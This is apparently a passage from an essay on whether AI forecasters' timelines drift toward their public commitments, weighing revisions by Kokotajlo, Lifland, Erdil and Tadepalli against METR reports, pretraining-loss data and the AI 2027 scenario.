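Progress in 2025 was fast by historical standards but slower than some people had thought likely. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for a much larger jump, which did not come. A forecaster who had expected that jump could therefore lengthen her timelines even though progress was accelerating.

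The team also checked its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something the scenario places 24 months after publication would take

24 / 0.65 = 37 months.

They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%. Their forecasts moved in line with these grades, lengthening while events seemed to fall behind and shortening as events seemed to catch up. But the same people made both the forecasts and the grades, so checking them requires other measurements.

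The largest recent revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to revise their forecasts sharply if their estimate was right.

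Others have interpreted the same acceleration differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April of that year. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later, in which case AI need not have caused the acceleration.

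OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, offers another check. Pachocki (2026) published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* 12 days after the November revision, so they could not have caused it. Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

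Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The change came just after Kokotajlo and Lifland stopped lengthening their forecasts and shortly before they began to shorten them. This makes it less likely that their recent revisions were drift alone.

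The rapid fall in pretraining loss doesn't show that the revisions were the right size. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up all at once. If so, the rapid fall may soon end. Pretraining loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

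The sharp change does not appear in two broader measures of capability either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Evidence from November also pointed towards longer timelines. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared *AI 2027* with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that the tasks in the scenario were more than 100 times as long as those AI could complete at either company with 80% reliability.

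The November revision may therefore have been too large, but that would be drift only if commitment to the scenario made its authors overreact. Others also shortened their timelines after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that this would set off an explosion in AI capabilities.

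Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the *AI 2027* team thought it likely. Drift could explain this difference, but so could different models or knowledge. Several of these commentators have also spent years writing about short timelines, so they are not a proper comparison group.

### A forecaster with long timelines

The same test applies, in reverse, to people who have publicly argued that AI will take a long time.

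Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is known for long timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil said the evidence was too weak to expect AI to keep making itself much better without more computer chips and data.

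He did not dismiss the possibility, and he agreed with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan for it. But his 20% doesn't reveal how he responded to the news. Someone who started at 10%, and thought METR's findings were twice as likely if an explosion was coming, should now be at

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 18%.

Someone who started at 20% and ignored the report would give almost the same answer. The 2040 median has the same limitation, since a single date can't show whether he has revised his forecast enough.

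Erdil's reason for expecting a long wait also makes his forecast less sensitive to some kinds of contrary evidence. Epoch AI noted that people can have long timelines because they think test scores are a poor guide to human-level AI, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. High scores should then hardly affect their forecasts. That can be reasonable, but they need to name other results that would change their minds. Otherwise, they could remain confident for years whatever AI systems do.

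Sceptics can also change a view they have defended in public. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings. Soon afterwards, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explained why he had become less comfortable with that position. He thought that more computing power for experiments might have caused much of the acceleration, and that METR's findings gave little evidence about whether automated research would lead to superintelligence.

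### What people in the field say about the pressure

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that short timelines attract money and attention. This gives people an incentive to predict AGI soon, and their forecasts are hard to check if they keep their reasons secret. Critics objected to the word "scam", which suggests deliberate deceit. Belief drift doesn't require deceit, though, because an incentive can influence sincere people too. The essay is one person's account of the field, and Taylor did not measure how much anyone's forecast had changed.

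In 2021, when his median for AGI was 2060, Lifland allowed for this kind of pressure by generally assuming that people in AI safety were either biased towards short timelines or selected for them. Three years later, he thought that spending time with such people had helped to shorten his own timelines. Of these forecasters, he comes closest to reporting drift, but he attributed the change to the people around him, not to the work itself. He may also have learned something from them, and he was unsure of his memory.

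People can also start sorting each other into groups by their timelines. Lifland's old rule was to discount forecasts partly because of who made them, and Tadepalli contrasts "people who have long timelines" with an AI safety community that shares certain assumptions. If a forecast marks someone as a member of a group, she may lose friends or standing by changing it. These remarks show that people notice the groups, but not that anyone has changed a forecast to stay in one.

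Forecasters also admit they can't fully explain their disagreements. In notes published by the AI Futures Project, one of its forecasters guessed that the largest remaining reason Kokotajlo expected automated coding sooner was a "pure vibes-level difference". Such intuitions could come from long experience or from years of imagining a particular future, and the person who has them may not know which.

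### Too few people and no direct study

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions count against strong drift, but they can't rule out a modest effect. Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived rises by 10 percentage points with each year around her median. Drift of 3 points would then bring her median forward by

3 / 10 = 0.3 years,

or less than four months. The two men have often moved their medians by a year or more at a time, so nobody could pick out a shift that small.

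They also share a model, an office culture and many sources, so they provide less evidence than two independent forecasters would. They chose to write the scenario, and nobody knows what they would now believe if they had done something else.

Kokotajlo's revisions also came in runs, a pattern that has little to do with drift. Four in a row shortened his forecast, the next four lengthened it, and the last three shortened it again. A forecaster who takes full account of each piece of news should find it hard to guess the direction of her next revision, because if she could guess it, she should revise now. If each of the 11 revisions were equally likely to go either way, they would form three or fewer runs only about one time in 18. Kokotajlo may react too slowly to news, as the stock analysts did. But some of his smaller changes may reflect the same piece of news, which would also produce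 runs.

No published study appears to have directly measured belief drift among AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts show what two people believed before they wrote their scenario, but nobody has supplied a comparison group.
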